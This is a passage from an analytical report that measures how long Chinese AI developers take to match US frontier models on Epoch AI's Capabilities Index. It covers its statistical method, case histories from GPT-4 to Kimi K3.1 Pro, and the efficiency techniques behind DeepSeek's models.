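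The method assumes that an unresolved record is as likely to be matched as other records that were still unmatched at the same age. That may be too optimistic for the two newest records, because K3, the best Chinese model in the data, was 4.4 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro and more than five points short of Fable 5. But the error is limited, because the six-month share must fall between 50% (9/18), if Chinese developers match none of the three unresolved records within six months, and 67% (12/18), if they match all three.

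The list will have changed since September. Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't in the September data and may have resolved one or more of the three cases. US developers have also set at least one new record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

### How the rate changes with the rules

The next table repeats the Kaplan-Meier calculation with different definitions of a match, a start date or a record.

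| Way of counting | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one point below (main version) | 6% | 56% | 93% | 93% | 182 days |
| Strictly above the US score | 0% | 44% | 86% | 93% | 189 days |
| At most two points below | 11% | 87% | 94% | 94% | 161 days |
| From the US announcement | 6% | 53% | 84% | 92% | 182 days |
| New generations only | 0% | 43% | 86% | 86% | 203 days |
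| Gains of at least two points only | 0% | 39% | 85% | 85% | 204 days |

The share matched within six months is the least stable figure, ranging from 39% to 87% depending on the counting rules, while the median wait stays between 161 and 204 days. Many waits are close to half a year, so a small change in the rules moves several of them across the six-month cutoff. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's wait of 182 days is within half a year measured in days but one day over six calendar months. Counting it as late would lower the main estimate from 56% to 49%.

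**The allowance.** A two-point allowance is as reasonable as a one-point one, since the 90% confidence intervals of the five latest US records all extend more than two points in each direction. It nearly doubles the share matched within six months compared with the strict rule. Some cases depend on hundredths of a point. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.04 points below o3-pro, just outside the main rule's one-point allowance. Had the gap been 0.04 points smaller, matching o3-pro would have taken 174 days instead of 231.

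Counting from a model's announcement instead of its release matters most for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Moonshot matched it 321 days later, or after more than ten months. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI lists as released 15 days after its announcement, no longer counts as a record, because OpenAI had already announced o3, a better model. Claude Mythos Preview does become a record, based on the score of 161 that scaling01 derived for it, and no Chinese model had matched it after 147 days. This count assumes that the o3 announced in December was as capable as the one released in April.

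**Major generations.** Several of the 18 records are small updates. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.29 points, and Qwen 3.6 Plus matched both at once. The "new generations" row keeps only the first record from each whole-numbered generation: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, o1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The last row keeps GPT-4 and every record that raised the frontier by at least two points. In both rows, Chinese models matched about 40% of the records within six months, so Chinese developers have been slower to match large US advances than small ones, though each row has only eight or nine records.

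The results also depend on which edition is used. In Epoch AI's edition with data to about January 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.0, Qwen3-235B-Thinking 145.3 and o3 146.8. The pairings for R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking are the same as in the September edition. R1 also outscored o1-preview, which came out on the same day as o1-mini, so R1 took at most 130 days to match o1-preview.

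Epoch AI's editions differ on when a Chinese model matched o3. In the January edition, none had done so after eight months. In the May 2026 edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of o3 after 229 days, which counts as a match. In the September edition, Kimi K2 Thinking matched it after 204 days. In all three editions, o3 is not among the US models matched within six months.

Refitting the scores also changes how much Chinese models appear to have improved in late 2025. From July to December, the best Chinese score rose by only 0.02 points in the January edition, but from 144.77 to 146.47 in the September one. The September scores show that Chinese progress continued, though on either set it was slower than that of the US frontier, which gained about eight points between o3-pro in June and GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

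### How uncertain the rate is

Ten Chinese releases produced all 15 matches, so the cases aren't independent. Qwen2.5-72B matched four US records on the same day. If Alibaba hadn't released it, those four would have gone unmatched until DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, more than six months after each was set. The share of US records matched within six months would then be 38% instead of 56%.

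Other releases had less influence. Without K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have matched GPT-5.2 Pro 15 days later, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max would have matched GPT-5.3 Codex 17 days later, leaving the six-month share unchanged.

A cautious way to allow for this dependence is to treat the data as ten independent observations, one for each Chinese release. With Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, the 90% ranges are then:

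- 1% to 30% for a match within three months
- 32% to 78% within six months
- 69% to 99% within 12 months

Treating all the records as independent would narrow the six-month range only slightly, to 36–77%. The dependence has little effect because a release that matches several records at once usually matches the newer ones after a short lag and the older ones after a long lag. K3, for example, matched one record within six months and another after more than six months.

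These ranges don't account for errors in the scores or for the choice between the rules in the table above. The data therefore support a six-month base rate of roughly one half, but they are also consistent with one third or three quarters. The evidence is clearer for very short and very long gaps. Matches within three months have been rare, and waits of more than a year have been even rarer since GPT-4.

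### Leaps

Counting leaps requires tracking the lag over time. The simplest measure, the backward-looking lag, uses the table of matches. On any day, it is the age of the newest US record that a Chinese model has matched. This lag dropped nine times after Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4.

| Chinese release | Days since last drop | Lag before (days) | Lag after (days) | Drop (days) | US records newly matched |
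|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Sep 2024) | 104 | 555 | 91 | 464 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 123 | 214 | 130 | 84 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 128 | 258 | 162 | 96 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | 58 | 220 | 116 | 104 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 104 | 220 | 204 | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 82 | 286 | 231 | 55 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Mar 2026) | 63 | 294 | 175 | 119 | 2 |
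| Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 49 | 224 | 182 | 42 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | 58 | 240 | 161 | 79 | 2 |

Four releases count as leaps with a threshold of three months (91 days): Qwen2.5-72B, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The two releases that drew the most attention, the original R1 and K3, fall just short. A threshold of two months would include both, for a total of six, while a threshold of six months would leave only Qwen2.5-72B.

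Most of these drops in the lag are no larger than one would expect from irregular releases. For the lag to stay constant, each drop would on average have to equal the number of days since the previous one. After Qwen2.5-72B, a drop came every 83 days on average, so a three-month drop is only slightly larger than a constant lag requires. The eight drops since then total 595 days over a period of 665 days, so the lag just after a release grew from 91 days in September 2024 to 161 in July 2026.

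The size of a drop also depends on when US developers released their models. A Chinese model that matches one more US record shortens the lag by the time between that record and the previous one. The May 2025 version of R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking each matched a single new record and count as leaps only because US records were then more than three months apart. Of the 464 days by which Qwen2.5-72B shortened the lag, 352 come from the year after GPT-4's release, when no US model beat GPT-4 on the ECI.

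scaling01 prefers trend lines for this reason. In a version of that approach, one looks up when Epoch AI's fitted US trend reached the score of the best Chinese model. This also gives a short list of leaps of at least three months, but a different one: Qwen2.5-72B (about seven months), DeepSeek-V3 (between six and seven) and K3 (just over three). The DeepSeek-V3 figure is doubtful because the US trend itself jumps by almost five points in September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Any Chinese score inside that jump gets the same date.

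Only Qwen2.5-72B counts as a leap by both methods, so the evidence for a real leap is strongest in late 2024, when the lag fell from a year and a half to a few months and didn't return to its old level. After that, the data are consistent with steady progress that shows up in uneven steps.

K3 might still mark a change in how quickly Chinese models catch up. In July 2026, scaling01 wrote that later Chinese releases would show whether it was a break in the trend or an outlier. Within a month, Qwen 3.8 Max reached 156.42 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 155.18, so K3 wasn't one developer's isolated success. But neither model matched a more recent US record than K3 had.

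### Selection error

People often judge how fast China catches up from a different set of cases than the 18 records. They remember a Chinese release that matched a well-known US model and forget the US models that had no Chinese equal for months. Qian describes a general form of this mistake, in which observers take "examples as the whole landscape" and overreact to evidence that confirms their fears.

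Anyone who starts from a Chinese release and looks for a US model it matches will always find one, because any strong model equals some recent US model. K3 matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, after seven days and Claude Opus 4.8 after 49 days, but neither US model had set a record. The newest US record that K3 matched was 161 days old. Someone who collects only pairs such as K3 and Opus 4.8 will conclude that Chinese developers need only weeks to catch up, and later US successes can't correct that impression because they never enter the sample.

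The choice of dates can introduce the same error. Interest in the lag peaks just after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is at its lowest. The lag averaged 161 days (5.3 months) on the nine days when it dropped, compared with 196 days (6.4 months) across every day from 19 September 2024 to 1 September 2026. Measuring only on release days therefore makes the lag look about a month shorter than it usually is.

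The base rate counts a match by any Chinese developer, which is easier than a match by one named in advance. DeepSeek alone matched only three of the 15 oldest records within six months, compared with nine for all Chinese developers together. scaling01 notes a similar bias in projections based on Moonshot and Z.ai, two developers that look strong partly because analysts picked them after their bets had paid off. Alibaba gets less attention than DeepSeek or Moonshot but was first to match nine of the 15 records, while Moonshot was first for four and DeepSeek for two.

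## What happened in the best-known cases?

In most of the best-known cases, a company or the press declared a Chinese model equal to a leading US one weeks or months before any Chinese model matched that US model on the ECI. The early claims usually rested on one or two skills, such as mathematics or front-end coding, and were often right about those. The match times below come from the September 2026 scores.

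### GPT-4: more than a year

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Seven months later, on 17 October, Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, introduced Ernie 4.0 and claimed it was in no way inferior to GPT-4.

Independent scores for models from that time don't support Baidu's claim. Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released that November, scores 117.26 in the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. That is level with GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.62), OpenAI's previous model, and more than eight points below GPT-4 (125.76). No other Chinese model from before May 2024 scored noticeably higher. Ernie 4.0 might have been an exception that the index missed, but even then there is little evidence for Baidu's claim.

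Which Chinese model reached GPT-4 first depends on the edition. In the January edition it was DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125.54 and was released on 7 May 2024, 420 days after GPT-4. In the September edition it was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month later, 451 days after GPT-4. Both counts are less exact than they look, because GPT-4's 90% interval in the January edition is almost 12 points wide.

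By the time DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had already outscored GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o six days later. Chinese developers caught up with those three newer models in September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B.

### o1-preview: four months

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview called R1-Lite 69 days later, on 20 November, and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, and it scored higher than o1-preview on the ECI.

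The wait may have been even shorter, at 105 days. In the January 2026 edition, DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024, already scores higher than o1-preview (136.51 against 135.25). However, Epoch AI gives the original V3 and its March 2025 update a single score, so some of that ability may have come with the update.

DeepSeek presented R1 as the equal of the full o1, which OpenAI had released 34 days earlier. R1 scored slightly lower on the ECI, with 139.33 to o1's 142.28 in the January edition, although their 90% intervals overlap. DeepSeek matched o1 with an update to R1 in May 2025, 162 days after o1's release. OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model than o1, a month before R1 came out.

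R1 did better on other measures. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that R1 briefly matched the top US model in February 2025. If that finding is based on Arena's votes, as the AI Index's figure for the current gap is, users liked R1's answers as much as the best US model's.

Investors reacted as if the gap had closed. Nvidia, the US company that designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts both reactions and calls the belief that China had caught up only half right. Qian thinks many people in the US are still in the "DeepSeek shock", and that it shapes how they interpret every later Chinese release.

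### o3 and GPT-5: the long wait

Nothing similar happened after OpenAI's next two major releases, o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks after GPT-5, but V3.1 scored more than 11 points lower in the January 2026 edition.

Moonshot made the boldest claim of that year. On 6 November 2025, 91 days after GPT-5, it released Kimi K2 Thinking and published these comparisons, which Mint's *What is Kimi AI?* reported under a headline about beating ChatGPT and Claude:

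| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 44.9% | 41.7% | 32% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 60.2% | 54.9% | 24.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 83.1% | 87% | 64% |

Mint also noted that Moonshot's model did not do as well in Arena's ranking. In the January edition of the ECI, it was about five points behind GPT-5 but matched o3, which had been released nearly seven months before it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus matched GPT-5 on 31 March 2026, after 236 days rather than the three months the headline implied.

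Many observers were waiting for DeepSeek instead. Its V4 came out on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had raised the frontier again. In its technical paper, DeepSeek wrote that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that DeepSeek described V4's reasoning and agentic abilities as comparable to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Those three models were between 4.4 and 5.2 months old when V4 came out.

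DeepSeek's estimate is more modest than its published benchmark results, but probably still a little optimistic. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, and the first Chinese model to match Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released 25 days after V4. A developer also has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so the upper half of DeepSeek's range deserves more weight.

V4 caused much less alarm than R1 had. Three fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reviewed it, and all three judged that the US was still ahead:

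- Chris McGuire saw no evidence that Chinese companies were shrinking the gap. He pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did about as well as V4 on most public benchmarks, so the leading Chinese developers were closer to one another than to the US frontier.
- Jessica Brandt called V4 an incremental advance over other Chinese models.
- Michael Horowitz thought the size of the gap was the wrong thing to ask about. In his view, a cheap, downloadable model that is good enough can spread further than a better one that isn't, and the country that puts AI to use fastest will gain most from it.

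### GLM-5.2 and the first summer alarm

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, 16 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and four days after it released Claude Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news item on the release, reports that the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 to citizens the day before, and that Anthropic had suspended access altogether. The timing helped Z.ai because it left Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the natural US models to compare with GLM-5.2.

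Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of Opus 4.8. Some results support this. On PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent must improve four language models by further training, GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, Opus 4.8 34.1% and Fable 5 30.7%. GLM-5.2 also overtook Fable 5 in Design Arena's web page design contest. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributed that win to the model's use of templates.

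Results differed on other kinds of agentic work. In Arena's web development ranking, GLM-5.2 was 61 points behind Fable 5, so voters should prefer Fable 5 about 59% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which tests how well models prepare spreadsheets, presentations and memos, GLM-5.2 was 321 points behind Fable 5 and 90 points behind Opus 4.8. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 should win about 86% of its comparisons with GLM-5.2 on that test.

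GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 in general ability. Opus 4.8 scores higher than GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI, and no Chinese model before Kimi K3 had come within a point of GPT-5.2 Pro.

The people Axios interviewed disagreed more about China's wider AI capabilities than about GLM-5.2 itself. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought it quite possible that China had much better models it hadn't released. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, doubted that China had the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Neither view follows from GLM-5.2's test scores, which are evidence only about what Z.ai had released.

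### Kimi K3: was the US lead gone?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, seven days after the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the claims went further. Axios said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" and quoted the analyst Kim Isenberg as saying "the entire game has changed". In October, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, still described K3 as having practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model.

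The evidence for this view was K3's first place in front-end coding, its third place on the Artificial Analysis index and its price. Axios argued that K3 didn't have to be the best model to upset the market. A company that can get nearly the same quality for 40% less, and run the model on its own computers, may not care which model is better.

Bloomberg Businessweek ran its own test with Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It had seven Chinese and US models build a website for a fictional coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked perfectly, apart from occasional design flaws. The site cost $11.91 to build with K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5. The result is useful to someone who needs a simple website, but it is weak evidence about the frontier because most of the models completed the task perfectly, which makes it hard to tell which is more capable.

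scaling01 disagreed with the claims about K3 on three grounds besides its weaker mathematics and ECI score. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, probably more than Opus 4.8, so beating Opus 4.8 on some tests would not show that Moonshot had the better design. K3 also needed more computation than US models to reason its way to an answer. And scaling01 expected the next US models, which were not yet public, to be much larger again.

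Part of the dispute was over what counts as a lead. K3's results in July supported the claim that buyers had a Chinese alternative to the best US model for common coding jobs, but not the broader claim that Chinese developers could do everything US developers could. Neither Chinese nor US data showed K3 matching Fable 5 overall.

By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the gap between the US and China was "narrow and fragile". The drop fits scaling01's expectation that stronger US models were coming.

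### GLM-5.3: a second release in two months

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training on practical tasks, and has about a quarter as many parameters as K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model tied with K3 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol and three behind Claude Opus 5.

The gains were concentrated in coding and cybersecurity. On Code Bench, Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.8 and 39.5% for Fable 5. It was weaker on general knowledge. It correctly answered 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than some older Claude Opus and Grok models.

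Interconnects expresses some disbelief that Chinese developers could keep up with so few resources. Its main explanation is that US developers take longer to release finished models. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which gives Chinese developers time to keep raising their scores.

The cyber results also raised security concerns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that downloadable models with near-frontier cyber skills would significantly increase the threat from attackers. Z.ai withheld the model's parameters for about two weeks so that security partners could test it.

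### Autumn 2026: new US models and three Chinese replies

AFP reported on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had each released a new model by mid-November.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within 2.3 points of the best Anthropic model on LiveBench in early October. Later that month, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, in which private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the weight. DeepSeek's model scored 32 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored higher than DeepSeek's, with 36.

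V4.1 Flash did much better on one part of the index, FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The projects' maintainers set the standard, which is whether they would accept the changes. V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) but behind Opus 5.5, which had the top score.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 50 days after Astra and 31 days after Opus 5.5. The company's main comparison, reported in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for Astra. According to Inc. Russia, Moonshot also claimed, based on internal tests, that the model matched Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on financial and document work.

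The Terminal-Bench claim held up. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, the highest score of any model in its index. But on two science-heavy parts of the same index, K3.1 Pro scored little more than half as much as the leader:

| Test in version 5 of the index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best US model named |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 67% | below 67% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 37% | 68% (Opus 5.5) |
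| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work) | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Whole index | 46 | 58 (Opus 5.5) |

ITHome adds that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was three points on version 4.3 of the index and 12 on version 5. By late November, the gap had grown by 15 points. If both of ITHome's figures refer to the same two models, the new tests account for nine of those points and newer models, mainly Claude Fable 5.2, for the other six.

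Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November without open weights. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company claimed scores near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro. However, Tom's Hardware had the impression that users liked it less than earlier Qwen models, which fits its ninth place in Arena's front-end coding ranking.

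By late November, Fable 5.1 was also no longer Anthropic's best public model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming tasks, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1. A Chinese model that had just passed Fable 5.1 at coding could therefore still be well behind Fable 5.2.

### Claude Mythos Preview: no match found

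There is no evidence that a Chinese developer had matched Claude Mythos Preview by 1 December 2026, 238 days after Anthropic announced it. At that date, 80,000 Hours still expected an equally good Chinese model "within months". Udinmwen reports that Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk in June that GLM would reach the Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027.

The evidence is clearest for cybersecurity, the skill Mythos Preview became known for. Barry estimates that in August GLM-5.3 was level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so it could release the model openly. Moonshot says the model is weaker than closed systems at finding flaws.

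A match in general ability is harder to rule out. K3 was almost four points below scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro needed to gain only 2.7 points on K3 to count as a match. Scaling01's trend line for Moonshot rises 3.7 points in 99 days. However, K3.1 Pro's low scores on expert questions and scientific work make it doubtful that its general ability rose that much.

### What the fast cases share

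For each US model, the table shows the number of days from its release until someone presented a Chinese model as its equal, and until a Chinese model first matched it on ECI.

| US model | Chinese model presented as its equal | Main basis | Days to the claim | Days to the first ECI match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Ernie 4.0 | Baidu's statement | 217 | 451 |
| o1-preview | R1-Lite | Mathematics | 69 | at most 130 |
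| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics and coding | 34 | 162 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Expert questions and web search | 91 | 236 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Agentic work | 16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Front-end coding | 37 | none by 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Command-line work | 31 | no data |

When Chinese developers matched a US model, they did so one to eight months after the claim. Opus 4.8 was matched soonest, partly because it was not the best US model when Anthropic released it.

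The best-supported claims of quick catch-up concern skills that a computer can test. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer. A developer can therefore train a model on thousands of such tasks by rewarding correct results, and see at once how close it has come to a rival. Broad knowledge and scientific judgement are harder to improve this way, and K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were weakest in those areas.

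Epoch AI warns in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that highly specialised models can get low ECI scores despite being very capable within their domain. So R1-Lite may have equalled o1-preview at mathematics after 69 days, even though a match in general capability took longer.

Several of the fast releases also built on an existing Chinese base model. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, including V3's training, so about 85% of R1's compute went into V3. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2, and Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3. In 2023, by contrast, no Chinese developer is known to have had a base model close to GPT-4, so further training could not have closed the gap quickly.

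Even with both advantages, a developer may not quickly match a frontier model overall. Moonshot had released the base model Kimi K2 four months before K2 Thinking, and K2 Thinking did well on tests with clear answers, but it was still about five points behind GPT-5. K3, by contrast, matched GPT-5.3 Codex in a little over five months without an existing base model to build on. It has almost three times as many parameters as K2, so Moonshot must have trained a new base model for it.

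## How much was due to algorithmic efficiency?

Better methods explain a large part of how Chinese developers have matched US models, but US companies' methods were also improving. A match usually takes half a year, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability probably falls by a factor of two to five. There is little evidence that Chinese developers have improved efficiency faster than this general trend.

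### Effective compute and the FLOP estimate

Methods and chips both count towards a model's effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A Chinese developer with a fifth of a US rival's training compute must train its model five times as efficiently to match the rival's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as part of this efficiency, because it also lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

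Companies often don't publish a model's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Making a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this formula to 809 models.

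DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Two shorter training stages added 4.7% to the chip hours. Increasing the compute by the same percentage gives 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap to train

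Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which alternate between two types of layer. Attention layers gather information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of V3's feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while shared experts process every token. Because of this design, called mixture of experts, V3 uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token.

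If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the bonus goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones.

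*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates from earlier research that a mixture-of-experts design roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given capability. A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much compute, the ratio of total to active parameters, but it would also have been more capable.

V3's attention layers save memory by using multi-head latent attention. To look back at earlier tokens, an ordinary model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer, a total of 2 × n × d numbers per layer for n attention heads of size d. Multi-head latent attention compresses both lists into one much shorter list, from which the model can reconstruct them, and stores only that list and a small record of the token's position.

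This mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* lists a training gain of 1×, meaning no gain, for multi-query attention, an older way to shrink the same memory. Cheaper text generation does help with reinforcement learning, though, because the model has to write many answers during training.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed in theory but can increase rounding error. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so a single extreme value can force the program to round all the others coarsely. To reduce this error, DeepSeek gave every group of 128 activations (the intermediate results) its own scale. It also moved running totals to a more precise format after every 128 elements, and kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the attention calculation, in higher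 precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit version's training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between machines. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule sends one batch of data while the chips work on another. Overlapping all the communication with calculation would roughly halve the training time.

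The mixture-of-experts design raises algorithmic efficiency because it gives more capability per operation. Eight-bit arithmetic and DualPipe instead make better use of the available chips, letting each one do more operations per hour without changing the total number needed. Their savings therefore appear in comparisons of chip hours or dollars but not of FLOP.

### R1 and the reasoning method

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Many earlier systems needed a second network, often as large as the model, to predict how good an answer would be. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers with one another instead:

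1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program or another model scores each answer, for example 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems, but it saves the computation the second network would require.

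R1's reasoning training added little compute to what V3 had used, but it improved performance a lot. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as conventional models trained with roughly ten times the compute. However, reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which training compute figures don't include.

DeepSeek was following OpenAI with R1. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described R1 as much less innovative than V3. He argued that every company was still spending so little on reasoning training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He thought any developer with a strong base model could briefly keep up, but expected this to end as spending rose.

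Chinese developers took longer to match o3 and GPT-5 than to match o1-preview, which fits his prediction. But the two later cases aren't enough to prove that rising spending was the reason.

### What later DeepSeek and Kimi models added

After R1, Chinese models improved for most of a year while their main training runs used little or no additional compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than R1. Moonshot reported that it trained Kimi K2, the base model for K2 Thinking, on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters. That is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula, less than V3 used.

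Kimi K2 Thinking nevertheless scored 6.4 ECI points more than R1, and the final version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost seven points more. Better methods and data probably account for much of this. The share is uncertain because both developers may have spent considerably more on reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did on R1, and the estimates for the base model and the experimental version don't capture that.

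Moonshot's main addition in K2 was MuonClip, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that kept a trillion-parameter run stable. But optimizers rarely reduce compute by much. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the choice of optimizer changed the compute requirement by less than a factor of two.

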